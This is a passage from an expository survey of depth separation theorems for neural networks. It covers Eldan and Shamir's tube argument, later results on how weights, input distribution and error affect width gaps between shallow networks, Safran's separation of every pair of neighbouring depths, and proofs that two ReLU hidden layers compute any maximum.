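The sharp edge of the ball allows the theorem to cover shallow networks with arbitrary weights. A Gaussian distribution would give tubes without a sharp edge, because the Fourier transform of a Gaussian is tiny at high frequencies but never 0, and large weights could amplify those tiny values. *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* (Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira, 2026) describes Eldan and Shamir's density as tailored to the Fourier proof. Its Gaussian version of the theorem limits the size of the shallow network's weights.

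### How little the tubes cover

The tubes overlap near the origin and cover every point within distance R_d of it. The proof does not rely on these low frequencies, where the shallow network may match the target. Farther out, the tubes spread apart. At distance 2R_d from the origin, a tube of radius R_d contains only points whose direction is within 30 degrees of its central line, because the sine of the angle is at most 1/2.

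On a circle, that is a third of all points. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere is nearly perpendicular to any given line, so the share is minute. It roughly halves with each added dimension:

| Inputs d | Share of the sphere at distance 2R_d inside one tube | Tubes needed to cover the sphere, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 8 |
| 10 | 0.06% | about 1,800 |
| 30 | 3 × 10^(−10) | about 3 billion |
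| 100 | 1.5 × 10^(−31) | about 7 × 10^30 |

Each tube covers a smaller share of spheres farther out. Once the sphere's radius is a few times R_d, that share falls below about e^(−d), and k tubes cover at most k times that. With 100 inputs, the tubes of a network with a trillion hidden units cover less than a billionth of a billionth of such a sphere.

If the target g is radial, then G is too, because φ is radial, and G's energy is spread evenly over each sphere around the origin. If the tubes cover a share s of a sphere, then a share 1 − s of G's energy there lies outside the tubes, where F is 0. No choice of weights can reduce this part of the error. To prove that depth-2 networks need exponential width to approximate some function well, it is therefore enough to find a radial target for which a constant share of G's energy lies beyond 2R_d.

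### Thin shells with random signs

Eldan and Shamir build this target from thin spherical shells. They take the region between distances α√d and 2α√d from the origin, where α is a large constant, and cut it into N shells of equal thickness, with N equal to a constant times d². The target is

ε₁g₁(x) + ε₂g₂(x) + ... + ε_N g_N(x)

where gᵢ is 1 inside the i-th shell and 0 elsewhere, and each sign εᵢ is +1 or −1. Moving outwards from the origin, the target is 0 at first, then jumps between +1 and −1 in a fixed irregular pattern, and is 0 again from distance 2α√d onwards.

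A thin shell has most of its energy at high frequencies. Its total energy is its volume, which is proportional to its thickness t. The amplitude of its Fourier transform at any frequency is also at most proportional to t, so the energy within a fixed range of low frequencies is at most proportional to t². The low-frequency share of the energy is therefore at most proportional to t. In Eldan and Shamir's estimate, the share within distance 2R_d of the origin is at most of order d times the shell's radius times its thickness. The radius is about √d, so if the thickness is a small constant times d^(−3/2), at least half of the energy lies beyond 2R_d. About d² shells of that thickness fill the region.

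The proof needs this property for gᵢ multiplied by φ, and smearing could move energy back towards the origin. But φ barely changes across such a thin shell, so gᵢφ is nearly a constant multiple of gᵢ, except in shells close to a distance where φ crosses 0. Eldan and Shamir set gᵢ to 0 on those shells and show that the remaining shells still have a total probability of at least 0.003/α. For each remaining shell, at least a quarter of the energy of gᵢφ lies beyond 2R_d.

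A sum of functions with a lot of high-frequency energy does not necessarily have much itself. If every sign were +1, neighbouring shells would merge into thicker ones, and the jumps between them, which produce the high frequencies, would disappear. Random signs prevent this. Let u and v be the high-frequency parts of two of the products. With signs ε₁ and ε₂, the energy of their sum is

|u|² + |v|² + 2ε₁ε₂⟨u, v⟩

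where |u|² is the energy of u and ⟨u, v⟩ measures how far u and v reinforce or cancel each other. If each sign is decided by a fair coin toss, ε₁ε₂ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the last term averages to 0. The same holds for every pair among the N shells. On average, then, the high-frequency energy of the whole sum equals the total of the shells' separate high-frequency energies, which is at least a quarter of the energy of the whole sum. At least one choice of signs must do as well as the average, and Eldan and Shamir take that choice as the target. Their proof shows that suitable signs exist but does not write them out.

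A network that outputs 0 everywhere has an average squared error equal to the total probability of the shells, since the target is +1 or −1 there and 0 elsewhere. At least a quarter of that error lies at high frequencies, almost entirely outside the tubes. So a depth-2 network whose width is far below the exponential bound can remove at most about three quarters of the error. Eldan and Shamir's last step instead uses the overlap of F and G and gives a smaller constant.

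Eldan and Shamir bound the total probability of the shells by 0.65/α, where α is a large constant, so the target is 0 on most inputs. The theorem therefore rules out depth-2 approximation only below a small error that stays fixed as d grows.

A ReLU network's output is continuous, so it cannot reproduce the jumps in the sum of shells. Eldan and Shamir therefore replace each jump with a steep slope, which changes the function by an average amount that shrinks as d grows. The depth-3 network approximates this sloped version to within a small constant, and its output is the function g in the theorem. Since g is close to the sum of shells, a depth-2 network that approximated g well would also approximate the sum, which is impossible.

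Telgarsky's complexity measure would not reveal this difficulty. Any straight line crosses the shells O(d²) times, so a depth-2 network with O(d²) units can match the target along any single line. It is hard to match the target along lines in all directions with the same units.

### Which units and targets the argument covers

The proof of the lower bound requires of each hidden unit only that its output depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs and grow no faster than some power of that sum. Each unit could apply a different nonlinear function, even one designed for the target, and the unit's Fourier transform would still lie on one line. Units that share a direction also share a tube, so the lower bound applies to the number of distinct directions, and adding units along directions the network already uses does not help.

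ReLU, sigmoid, threshold and polynomial units all meet the growth condition. A unit that computes e^z does not, because it grows faster than any power. The units in the depth-3 network must also be able to approximate one-variable functions accurately. Eldan and Shamir assume that about cRL/δ units can match, to within δ, any one-variable function that has Lipschitz constant L and is constant outside the interval from −R to R. The constant c depends on the type of unit and is 3 for ReLU, and the width of the depth-3 network is proportional to it. ReLU, sigmoid and threshold units satisfy this assumption too, but polynomials do not.

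The target does not have to be radial either. Venturi, Jelassi and colleagues (2021), in *Depth separation beyond radial functions*, apply the same strategy to the function

e^(2πi r(⟨v, x⟩ + ⟨w, ReLU(x)⟩))

where v and w are fixed vectors and r sets the speed of oscillation. ReLU(x) follows a different linear formula for each pattern of positive and negative inputs, so the function is a different wave in each of the 2^d regions that these patterns define. If w has enough sizeable entries, the waves point in exponentially many directions, and a small number of tubes misses most of them. Their distribution treats the inputs as independent, but it also has a heavy tail and a square-root density whose transform vanishes outside a bounded region. With both kinds of target, what defeats a single hidden layer is energy at high frequencies spread over very many directions.

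### Why the theorem has no bearing on iteration

Fein-Ashley's proof that iteration needs exponential depth cites this theorem alongside Telgarsky's. Eldan and Shamir's theorem involves two fixed depths, 2 and 3, and a target that depends on the distance from the origin. It has no repeatedly applied rule and no number of steps T. Its exponential lower bound is on width. The depth-3 network is not an unrolled recurrent network, because its two hidden layers do different jobs with different weights.

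The theorem shows only that a network of polynomial width needs at least three layers to approximate g closely. It cannot give a lower bound of four layers for g, because the depth-3 network computes g exactly. It also doesn't show that a few layers are enough to carry out a long iterated computation, because computing a function of the distance takes two stages for any number of inputs. The tube argument covers only networks with one hidden layer, because a unit in a second hidden layer can respond to many directions at once.

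## How weights, distribution and accuracy decide the gap between depth 3 and depth 2

Eldan and Shamir proved their exponential gap for a heavy-tailed distribution, a steep target and a small constant error, with no limit on the shallow network's weights. Later papers showed that the gap stays exponential under some changes to these conditions, but that a depth-2 network of polynomial width is enough under others.

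### Steepness, radius and error trade against each other

Suppose a target f has Lipschitz constant L, the inputs lie within distance R of the origin, and every depth-2 network of a certain width has error at least ε. In this section, "error" means the square root of the average squared difference between network and target, unless the text says "squared error" or "error at every point". Dividing f by a positive number a divides both L and ε by a. Stretching the inputs by a factor b, so that the target becomes f(x/b), multiplies R by b, divides L by b and leaves ε unchanged. Rescaling a network's weights compensates for either change, so the width bound stays the same. Safran, Eldan and Shamir state this trade-off between L, R and ε as a theorem.

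Neither change affects the ratio RL/ε. A target with slope 1,000 on the unit ball and an error of 0.1 is as hard as a target with slope 1 and an error of 0.0001. It is also as hard as a target with slope 1 and an error of 0.1 on a ball of radius 1,000.

In every exponential separation of depth 3 from depth 2 known in 2019, the ratio RL/ε (radius times slope, divided by error) grew at least as a power of the input dimension d. It was therefore unclear whether the difficulty came from the dimension or from the growing ratio. When the slope is constant and most inputs lie in the unit ball, Eldan and Shamir's theorem rules out only errors below order d^(−5), which is 10^(−10) at d = 100, ignoring constants. Safran, Eldan and Shamir asked whether an exponential gap was still possible with radius, slope and error all fixed.

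### Distributions without a heavy tail

*Depth Separation for Neural Networks* (Daniely, 2017) uses a bounded input distribution. The input is a pair of vectors x and x′, each drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the target is sin(πd³⟨x, x′⟩). A depth-2 ReLU network with weights of at most 2^d needs at least 2^(c·d·log d) units, for some constant c, to bring the error below about 1/3,650. A depth-3 network of polynomial size reaches any constant error. The target is a radial function of x + x′, because |x + x′|² = 2 + 2⟨x, x′⟩ for unit vectors.

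Daniely's proof covers any target of the form g(⟨x, x′⟩) where no low-degree polynomial approximates g. One example is g(t) = sin(πd³t), which crosses zero about 2d³ times between t = −1 and t = 1, far more often than a low-degree polynomial can.

In October 2026, Bortolotto and colleagues carried this strategy over to the standard Gaussian distribution, where each input is an independent normal variable. Their target is sin(4π√d |x|²). The weight condition concerns the contribution of each hidden unit to the output, including its output weight: the root-mean-square size of that contribution must be at most M. For every sufficiently large even d, a depth-2 network with a squared error of at most c²/2 then needs at least

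(c/4M) × 2^(d/4)

units, where c is a constant. A corollary puts the limit on the weights themselves. If no weight or constant exceeds a fixed multiple of d + log(1/ε), and ε is below some constant, a depth-2 network with error ε needs a width of order at least 2^(d/4)/(d + log(1/ε))². A depth-3 network that obeys the same weight limit needs a width of order at most d^(5/2)(d + log(1/ε))/ε. With ε fixed and all constants ignored, the exponential bound overtakes the polynomial one at about d = 160. The authors verified every theorem and lemma in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

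The proof sorts functions by polynomial degree instead of frequency. Since the target is radial, a unit can help only through the part of its output that remains after averaging over all rotations of the input. For example, x₁² − 1 averages to |x|²/d − 1, whose average square is 1/d of the original. In any even degree n, the share that remains is

K_n = (1 × 3 × ... × (n − 1)) / (d × (d + 2) × ... × (d + n − 2))

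This product equals 2^(1−d) at n = d and keeps shrinking in higher degrees. Bortolotto and colleagues use the looser estimate 2^(−d/2). With the exact value, their argument gives a width of order 2^(d/2)/M.

The target must also have a substantial part of degree d or more. With constant probability, |x|² lies within √d of d, and the target has about 8d half-waves over that range. A radial polynomial of degree below d is a polynomial in |x|² of degree below d/2, so it changes sign fewer than d/2 times. It therefore has the wrong sign on at least a quarter of the half-waves and misses a constant share of the target.

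Let A be the root-mean-square size of this high-degree part. With r units, the squared error is at least A² − 2rAM√K_d. This bound depends on the number of units and the size of their contributions only through the product rM, so larger weights can weaken it as much as more units do. If M grows as fast as √(1/K_d), the bound becomes trivial. Eldan and Shamir's sharp-edged tubes avoid this problem.

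### Balls, ellipsoids and targets that are not radial

Eldan and Shamir's target is a complicated sum of shells. Safran and Shamir (2016), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, derived a similar result for a much simpler function, equal to 1 inside a ball and 0 outside it. Each shell is a larger ball minus a smaller one, so about d² shells need about 2d² balls. If small depth-2 networks could approximate every ball to within δ, placing them side by side would give a depth-2 network that approximates the whole sum to within about 2d²δ. Eldan and Shamir's theorem rules out such a network when δ is a small constant times 1/d².

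For each ball, there is therefore a distribution under which depth-2 networks need exponential width to bring the squared error below c/d⁴, whatever their weights. The result extends to ellipsoids, because a network's first layer can absorb the linear map that turns an ellipsoid into a ball. A depth-3 network reaches a squared error of δ with a width of order d²/δ, which is about d⁶ when δ = c/d⁴. The target is simpler, but the lower bound applies only at very small errors. At d = 100, the theorem does not rule out depth-2 networks of smaller width with squared error above a constant times 10^(−8).

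*Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same decomposition for a function that flips between +1 and −1 within a thin band of distances. The function is a signed sum of 2m + 2 ball indicators, so if a network matched each indicator to within 1/(14(m + 1)), the signed sum of those networks would match the function to within 1/7.

Safran and Shamir also trained networks to recognise a ball, using 500,000 points in 100 dimensions whose distances from the origin were uniform between 0 and 2. A 3-layer network learned the ball better than much larger 2-layer networks. The experiment is only suggestive evidence for the theorem, because the theorem uses a different distribution and training may not find the best network of a given size.

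Besides balls, which are defined by Euclidean distance, Safran and Shamir considered piecewise linear functions of the L1 norm, |x₁| + ... + |x_d|. A depth-3 ReLU network can compute these functions exactly, but to approximate them to error ε, a depth-2 network needs a width of roughly 1/ε or an exponential in d, whichever is smaller. For constant ε, this lower bound is only a constant.

Venturi and colleagues obtained a much stronger bound for their oscillating non-radial target, again with a heavy-tailed distribution and no limit on the shallow network's weights. If the oscillation rate grows at least as fast as d², a depth-2 network with N units has a squared error of at least

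1 − N × α^d × (a power of d)

where α is a constant below 1. The target has absolute value 1 everywhere, so a network that always outputs 0 has a squared error of exactly 1. Any network with far fewer than exponentially many units does hardly better than that.

### Radial functions that are not steep

Safran, Eldan and Shamir proved that radial functions cannot give an exponential gap when radius, slope and error are all fixed. For any radial function with Lipschitz constant 1 on the unit ball, some depth-2 network is within ε of it at every point and has a width of at most

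exp(O(ε^(−9) log(d/ε)))

where O(·) hides a constant factor. The bound equals d/ε raised to a power of order ε^(−9). For a fixed ε, this is a polynomial in d.

The polynomial can be enormous because its exponent grows like ε^(−9), which is a billion at ε = 0.1. Ignoring the hidden constant, d/ε to the power of a billion is larger than e^d until d reaches about 26 billion. Safran, Eldan and Shamir also proved a bound of exp(O(d log(1/ε))), which is exponential in d but polynomial in 1/ε for fixed d, and is much smaller for any realistic number of inputs. The polynomial bound rules out an exponential gap as d grows without limit, but it does not provide small depth-2 networks for practical use.

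The proof starts from units that compute e^⟨w, x⟩, where w is a random vector of length 1. Averaging such units over all directions gives a function F_d that depends only on |x|. The average of about 36/ε² randomly chosen units is within ε of F_d everywhere on the unit ball. This number does not depend on d, even though each unit varies in only one direction. Replacing the exponential units with ReLUs takes on the order of 1/ε³ units in total.

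The dependence on d comes from the shape of F_d, which begins

F_d(|x|) = 1 + |x|²/(2d) + ...

To extract |x|², the network must multiply F_d − 1 by 2d, which also multiplies the errors by 2d. Combining several stretched copies of F_d cancels the unwanted powers and leaves any chosen even power |x|^(2k), using width (d/ε)^(O(k²)). A polynomial in |x|², whose degree depends on ε but not on d, then approximates the target.

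Safran, Eldan and Shamir showed that width polynomial in both d and 1/ε is not enough for depth-2 networks to approximate even the cone max(0, 1 − |x|), which doesn't oscillate. Under some distribution, a depth-2 network needs exponential width to reach an error of order d^(−6). The proof builds balls from differences of cones and then applies the theorem on balls. As in that theorem, the hardness appears only when the required error shrinks as d grows.

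### Uniform inputs and networks with small weights

*On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (Hsu, Sanford and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that the target is radial. For inputs uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d and any target with Lipschitz constant L, a depth-2 network of polynomial width achieves an average error of ε if L/ε is fixed. The cube's corners are √d from the origin, so RL/ε grows with d, but the gap between depth 3 and depth 2 still closes.

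The reason is that a gently sloping function on the cube consists mainly of slow waves. Suppose first that the target takes matching values on opposite faces of the cube. It is then a sum of waves whose frequency vectors K have whole-number entries, and the limit on its slope gives

π² × (the sum over K of α_K² |K|²) ≤ L²

where α_K is the strength of each wave. Dropping every wave with |K| > k costs a squared error of at most L²/(π²k²), whatever the dimension. For d = 100 and k = 2, about 64 million waves remain, compared with the 10^30 or so corners of the cube. Each wave varies in only one direction, so a modest number of hidden units can approximate it. For general targets, Hsu and colleagues first reflect the function so that its values match at the faces. Their full width bound grows with the square of the number of waves.

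Hsu and colleagues draw the first-layer weights at random and adjust only the output weights. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for such networks, but it does not separate depth 3 from depth 2. One of their hard functions is a sine wave in the sum of some of the inputs. This function varies in only one direction, so a depth-2 network that can choose its first-layer weights can approximate it easily.

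Suppose the inputs lie in a region of fixed radius, and the total size of the weights entering each unit of a deep network does not grow with d. Venturi and colleagues proved that, for any fixed error, a depth-2 network of polynomial width can then approximate the deep network at every point of the region. An exponential gap at a fixed radius and error therefore requires a deep network in which the total size of the weights entering some unit grows with d.

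### A gap with radius, slope and error all fixed

Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024) found such a case in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks: Separating the Dimension from the Accuracy*. They start from a function that takes two lists of d bits, x and y, and equals 1 if the number of positions where both lists contain a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. For x = (1, 0, 1) and y = (1, 1, 1), there are two such positions, so the value is 0. The theorem uses a continuous version of this function on the unit ball.

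Shrinking the lists of bits to fit inside the ball brings neighbouring lists to within 1/(4√d) of each other. A function that jumps between 0 and 1 over that distance has a slope that grows with √d. Safran, Reichman and Valiant avoid this growth by adding 2d inputs that the target ignores. They give each of the 2^(2d) possible pairs of lists its own point in these extra dimensions, with the points at least 0.4 apart. A ball in 2d dimensions has room for that many. The input distribution is uniform over small cubes placed around the combined points. The cubes stay at least 0.28 apart, so a slope of 3.6 is enough for any d.

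A depth-3 ReLU network of width 2d computes the target exactly on these cubes. For each position, two units in the first hidden layer compute

ReLU(4x + 4y − 5) − ReLU(4x + 4y − 6)

where x and y now stand for the two rescaled entries at that position. The result is 1 if both are near 1, and 0 if either is near 0. The second hidden layer receives the sum of these results and applies a zigzag that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones. Its weights grow to order d, so Venturi and colleagues' result does not apply. The target is not radial, and the inputs are far from uniform, so the other two positive results don't apply either.

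If the weights of a depth-2 network are at most C, it needs a width of at least e^(cd) divided by a power of C to bring the squared error down to 1/400. A similar bound holds for any constant error below 1/16. Always outputting 1/2 gives a squared error of 1/4, so a narrow network with moderate weights removes at most about three quarters of that error.

The lower bound rests on a classic theorem about threshold circuits, which are networks of units that output 0 or 1. It says that depth-2 circuits with moderate weights need exponential width to compute this function correctly on every input. A network with a small average error might still be wrong on many inputs, so the proof first has to repair those mistakes. It replaces each pair of lists with a longer, randomly scrambled pair that has the same answer. One step uses random lists x′ and y′ and the fact that, in arithmetic modulo 2,

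⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨x + x′, y + y′⟩ + ⟨x′, y′⟩ + ⟨x + x′, y′⟩ + ⟨x′, y + y′⟩

The proof also adds random bits and shuffles the positions. Averaging the network's output over many scrambled versions of the input gives the right answer for every input. Once the random choices are fixed, the scrambling only flips, copies and reorders bits. The first layer can absorb these operations, so the averaged network still has depth 2.

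### Unlimited weights in a bounded region

The theorems of Daniely and of Safran, Reichman and Valiant keep the inputs in a bounded region but limit the shallow network's weights. Eldan and Shamir's theorem allows any weights but requires a heavy-tailed input distribution. In the case k = 2, Safran's 2026 theorem allows unlimited weights on a bounded region, but it places every input exponentially far from the origin. Shrinking the region to the unit ball would make the target's slope exponential instead. It remains open whether the same gap holds with unlimited weights, a polynomial radius, and constant slope and error.

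The table compares the results, with c standing for a positive constant that differs from row to row.

| Theorem | Target | Distribution | Limit on depth-2 weights | Error | Width at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | Nearly radial, about d² shells | Heavy-tailed | None | Constant | At least c·e^(cd) |
| Safran and Shamir | Ball or ellipsoid | Heavy-tailed | None | Squared, c/d⁴ | At least c·e^(cd) |
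| Daniely | sin(πd³⟨x, x′⟩) | Uniform on two unit spheres | 2^d | Constant | At least 2^(c·d·log d) |
| Safran, Eldan and Shamir | Any radial function with slope at most 1 | Every point of the unit ball | None | ε | At most exp(O(ε^(−9) log(d/ε))) |
| Venturi and colleagues | Waves in exponentially many directions | Heavy-tailed, independent inputs | None | Squared, close to 1 | Exponential in d |
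| Hsu and colleagues | Any function with slope at most L | Uniform on the cube | None | ε | At most polynomial in d, for fixed L/ε |
| Safran, Reichman and Valiant | Parity of shared ones, constant slope | Small cubes in the unit ball | C | Squared, 1/400 | At least e^(cd) / (a power of C) |
| Safran, k = 2 | Slope at most 1 | Cubes exponentially far from the origin | None | Squared, 1/24 | More than 2^d/(2d) |
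| Bortolotto and colleagues | sin(4π√d \|x\|²) | Gaussian | Each unit's contribution at most M | Squared, c²/2 | At least (c/4M) × 2^(d/4) |

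## Separating every pair of neighbouring depths

Every exponential gap between two fixed depths described so far is between depths 2 and 3. Telgarsky's theorem covers deeper networks, but it requires the larger depth to grow with the problem. For ten years after Eldan and Shamir's paper, nobody proved an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower was at least 3, not even between depths 3 and 100.

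Existing methods could not prove an exponential separation between every pair of neighbouring depths. Eldan and Shamir's tube argument applies only to networks with a single hidden layer. Counting linear pieces cannot prove that a network of fixed depth needs exponential width, because one hidden layer with polynomially many units can produce as many pieces along a line as any fixed number of layers of polynomial width.

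In August 2026 Safran proved a separation between every pair of neighbouring depths for ReLU networks. Width of order d⁴ is enough to fit the target function at depth k + 1, while width 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) at depth k leaves a squared error of at least 1/24. Safran builds the target for each depth from 2^d small copies of the target for the previous depth.

### Copies at the corners of a cube

The construction starts from h₀(x) = max(0, 1 − |x₁|), with inputs drawn uniformly from the cube where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. A depth-1 network has no hidden layer, so it computes an affine function. The best affine approximation to h₀ is the constant 1/2, with a mean squared error of 1/12.

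To get a function that is hard for depth 2, Safran puts a tiny copy of h₀ at each of the 2^d corners of the cube [−1/2, 1/2]^d and restricts the inputs to these copies. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane, the d-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane. The proof requires every hyperplane to miss nearly all of the copies. This fails for the original corners, because the hyperplane x₁ = 1/2 passes through half of them. Safran therefore moves each corner by at most 1/(64d) in every coordinate so that no hyperplane contains more than d of the shifted corners. No arrangement can do better, since any d points lie on a common hyperplane. The copies are small enough that no hyperplane meets more than d of them.

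The deep network has to undo the shifts, and a table of 2^d shifts would take exponentially many units. Safran's shifts instead follow a rule that a network of polynomial size can compute. The rule uses on the order of d³ fixed groups of coordinates and gives each group a sign, +1 if it contains an even number of negative coordinates and −1 if it contains an odd number. A zigzag function built from 2d ReLUs computes one sign, so computing all of them takes on the order of d⁴ units. Each coordinate of the shift is a fixed weighted sum of the signs. Safran proves that suitable groups and weights exist but does not write them out. Tracking the constants through the proof gives a width of about 11d⁴, or 29 million units for d = 40.

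The deep network uses one hidden layer to compute the copying map

S(x) = (x − Δ(x) − τ(x)) / r

Here r is half the side of a small cube, Δ(x) is the shift at the corner nearest to x, and τ(x) replaces each coordinate of x by 1/2 or −1/2 according to its sign. If x lies in the copy at corner s, at relative position u, then x = s + Δ(x) + r·u. Subtracting the shift and the corner, then dividing by r, gives u. In one dimension, with r = 0.1 and no shift, the inputs 0.53 and −0.47 both become 0.3. The map S thus magnifies every small cube onto the full cube, so the function h₁(x) = h₀(S(x)) contains a copy of h₀ in each small cube.

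Applying S twice gives h₂(x) = h₀(S(S(x))), in which each of the 2^d small cubes contains 2^d smaller ones. The general target is h₀ after k − 1 applications of S. Its network has k − 1 hidden layers for the copying maps and one more, with three units, for h₀, so its depth is k + 1, counting the output layer.

### A narrow first layer misses most copies

The w hidden units of a depth-2 network define w hyperplanes, which together meet at most wd of the 2^d small cubes. On every other cube, each hidden unit is either off or on throughout, so the network is affine there and its squared error in approximating h₁ is at least 1/12.

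For a depth-3 network and h₂, the same count applies to the first hidden layer. On a cube that its hyperplanes miss, the first layer is affine and merges into the second, which leaves a depth-2 network facing an exact copy of h₁. Repeating the step once per layer shows that a depth-k network of width w has a squared error of at least

(1/12) × (1 − wd/2^d)^(k−1)

The argument does not depend on the size of the weights, because a hyperplane meets at most d cubes no matter how steep the unit is on either side of it.

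With d = 40 and k = 3, there are about 1.1 trillion outer cubes, each containing 1.1 trillion inner ones. Safran's limit on the width of the depth-3 network is 2^40/160, or about 6.9 billion units. Those units can cut at most 275 billion outer cubes, a quarter of the total. On the other three quarters, the network reduces to depth 2, and its remaining hidden layer cuts at most a quarter of the inner cubes. The network is therefore affine on at least 9/16 of the inner cubes, so its error is at least 9/16 of 1/12, or 0.047. The theorem's figure of 1/24, about 0.042, comes from a simpler estimate of the same product. A depth-3 network with 100 million units per layer has an even larger error, within 1% of that of the constant 1/2, while the depth-4 network computes the target exactly with 29 million.

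### The price is an exponential scale

In Safran's construction, no d + 1 of the shifted corners lie on one hyperplane, but some may come within about 2^(−d³) of doing so, and the cubes around them must be smaller than that. The copying map must therefore magnify by more than 2^(d³), and applying it k − 1 times magnifies by more than 2^((k − 1)d³).

Safran stretches the inputs by the same total factor, which reduces the target's Lipschitz constant to 1. For d = 40 and k = 3, every input then lies farther than 2^128,000 from the origin, a number with more than 38,000 digits. Without the stretching, the inputs fit inside the cube from −1 to 1, but the target is steeper by that factor. For larger k, the exponential radius also lets the theorem avoid a barrier from circuit complexity. It is also open for larger k whether radius and slope can both be polynomial in d.

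### One map, applied again and again

Apart from the final stretching, Safran's target is strictly an iterated computation, since it applies the same map S in each of T = k − 1 steps and then a fixed readout. A recurrent network could compute it by reusing one layer of about 11d⁴ units. Unrolling that network gives the depth-(T + 2) network in the theorem, with one hidden layer per step.

Removing even one of those layers greatly increases the width required. For d = 60 and T = 100, the unrolled network has depth 102 and about 146 million units in each copying layer. A network of depth 101 needs more than 96 trillion units in some layer to bring the error below 1/24. Shallower networks need as many, because they can be extended to depth 101 with layers that pass their output along. For the triangle map, by contrast, merging each pair of steps into a single layer only raises the width from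 2 to 4. One step of the triangle map selects one of two halves of an interval, whereas one step of S selects one of 2^d corners.

This is a sharper statement than Telgarsky's about the width needed to simulate iteration. When d, the number of coordinates in the state, is large enough, a network of polynomial width needs a layer for every step. The theorem still does not support Fein-Ashley's claim, because its exponential bound, 2^d/(2dT), is on width and grows with d. It even falls slowly as T grows.

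The iteration also needs extremely precise inputs, because each input encodes the corners for all the steps. The largest-scale part of each coordinate determines the corner for the first step, a part smaller by a factor of r determines the corner for the second, and so on. For d = 40, each step uses up at least 64,000 binary digits per coordinate, whereas a double-precision number holds 53.

### Exact computation on an ordinary cube

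A network with positive average error cannot equal the target everywhere, so Safran's hierarchy also separates neighbouring depths for exact computation, with the same exponential scale. For depths 4 and 3 the scale can be modest. Safran gives a target on the cube [−1, 1]^d with values between 0 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 2√d. A depth-4 network computes it with hidden layers of about d⁴ (up to a constant factor), 2d and 1 units. Any depth-3 network that equals it on the whole cube needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first hidden layer, which is about 13.7 billion for d = 40.

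The target comes from the pyramid t(x) = max(0, 1 − |x₁| − ... − |x_d|). The edge of the pyramid's base contains 2^(d−1) points around which some two-dimensional slice of t looks like max(0, x, y), up to a change of coordinates and a few extra ReLUs. A depth-2 network cannot match max(0, x, y) even on a tiny neighbourhood of the origin, because the network's creases run along complete straight lines and those of max(0, x, y) do not. A depth-3 network must therefore have a first-layer hyperplane through each of the 2^(d−1) points. Otherwise its first layer would be affine near one of them and would merge into the second, leaving a depth-2 network there.

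For t itself, this requirement is easy to meet because the hyperplane x_d = 0 contains all the points. Safran therefore shifts the points by the same parity rule as before, so that each hyperplane contains at most d of them. Counting then gives the lower bound.

Because the shift is so small, depth gives little advantage for approximating the shifted pyramid. The shifts in all coordinates add up to at most 1/(32(d − 1)), so the shifted pyramid differs from t by no more than that at any input. A depth-3 network computes t with 2d + 1 hidden units. For d = 40, a depth-3 network with 81 hidden units therefore comes within about 0.0008 of the shifted pyramid, but computing it exactly at depth 3 takes at least 13.7 billion hidden units.

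### How many layers the maximum needs

In work on exact computation, researchers have studied the maximum of d numbers more than any other function. A ReLU network can compute it with log₂ d hidden layers, rounded up, by taking pairwise maxima in each layer. The maximum matters because a 2005 theorem by Wang and Sun shows that every continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs is a sum, with plus and minus signs, of maxima of n + 1 affine functions. A depth that suffices for the maximum of n + 1 numbers is therefore enough for every function of n inputs that a ReLU network of any depth can compute.

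Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that the tournament uses the fewest possible hidden layers. This implied that computing the maximum of five numbers requires three hidden layers, one more than the tournament uses for four. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved the conjecture in 2023 for networks whose weights are whole numbers. Bakaev, Brunck and co-authors disproved it for unrestricted weights by constructing a network with two hidden layers that computes the maximum of five numbers.

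*Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (Rueß, Averkov and colleagues, 2026) then used a computer search to extend the range to ten numbers in its July version and twelve in its September version. Rueß and colleagues built their networks from blocks that each compute the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima, which takes two hidden layers. They looked for a weighted combination of these blocks that equals the maximum. Because the maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, they only had to check inputs sorted from smallest to largest, where the maximum of any two entries is the later one. This reduced the search to a finite system of linear equations, which they solved in exact arithmetic. Counting blocks that differ only in the order of their inputs as one, the combination used four blocks for six numbers and 16,536 for twelve. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing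 MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, found combinations for five to eight numbers with a similar search.

In October 2026, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues settled the question in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* by proving that two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of any number of inputs, and hence every continuous piecewise linear function. They gave two proofs and had one checked in Lean.

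The proofs translate the problem into geometry. Each maximum of linear functions corresponds to a polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners are the functions' coefficient vectors. The maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle. Adding two functions corresponds to adding every point of one polytope to every point of the other, and taking the larger of two functions corresponds to forming the smallest convex solid that contains both polytopes. One hidden layer can therefore build a slanted box, which is a sum of line segments, and a second can join the box to an extra point to form a pyramid.

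Cutting a polytope into pieces adds no depth, because the function of the whole is the sum of the functions of the pieces, corrected by the functions of their overlaps. The overlaps have lower dimension than the pieces, so they involve only maxima of fewer numbers, which an earlier step of the induction handles. The remaining step is to assemble a simplex from pyramids on slanted boxes, some counted positively and some negatively. Apart from lower-dimensional leftovers, Brunck and colleagues' combinatorial proof uses n! × 2^(n−2) pyramids, which is 960 for five numbers.

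A ReLU recurrent network that runs for T steps computes a continuous piecewise linear function of its starting state, however large T is. By the theorem, some network with two hidden layers computes the same function exactly. Exactness alone therefore never requires more than two hidden layers for iterated ReLU computations on real numbers. Greater depth can be necessary only if something else is limited, such as the width or the form of the weights.

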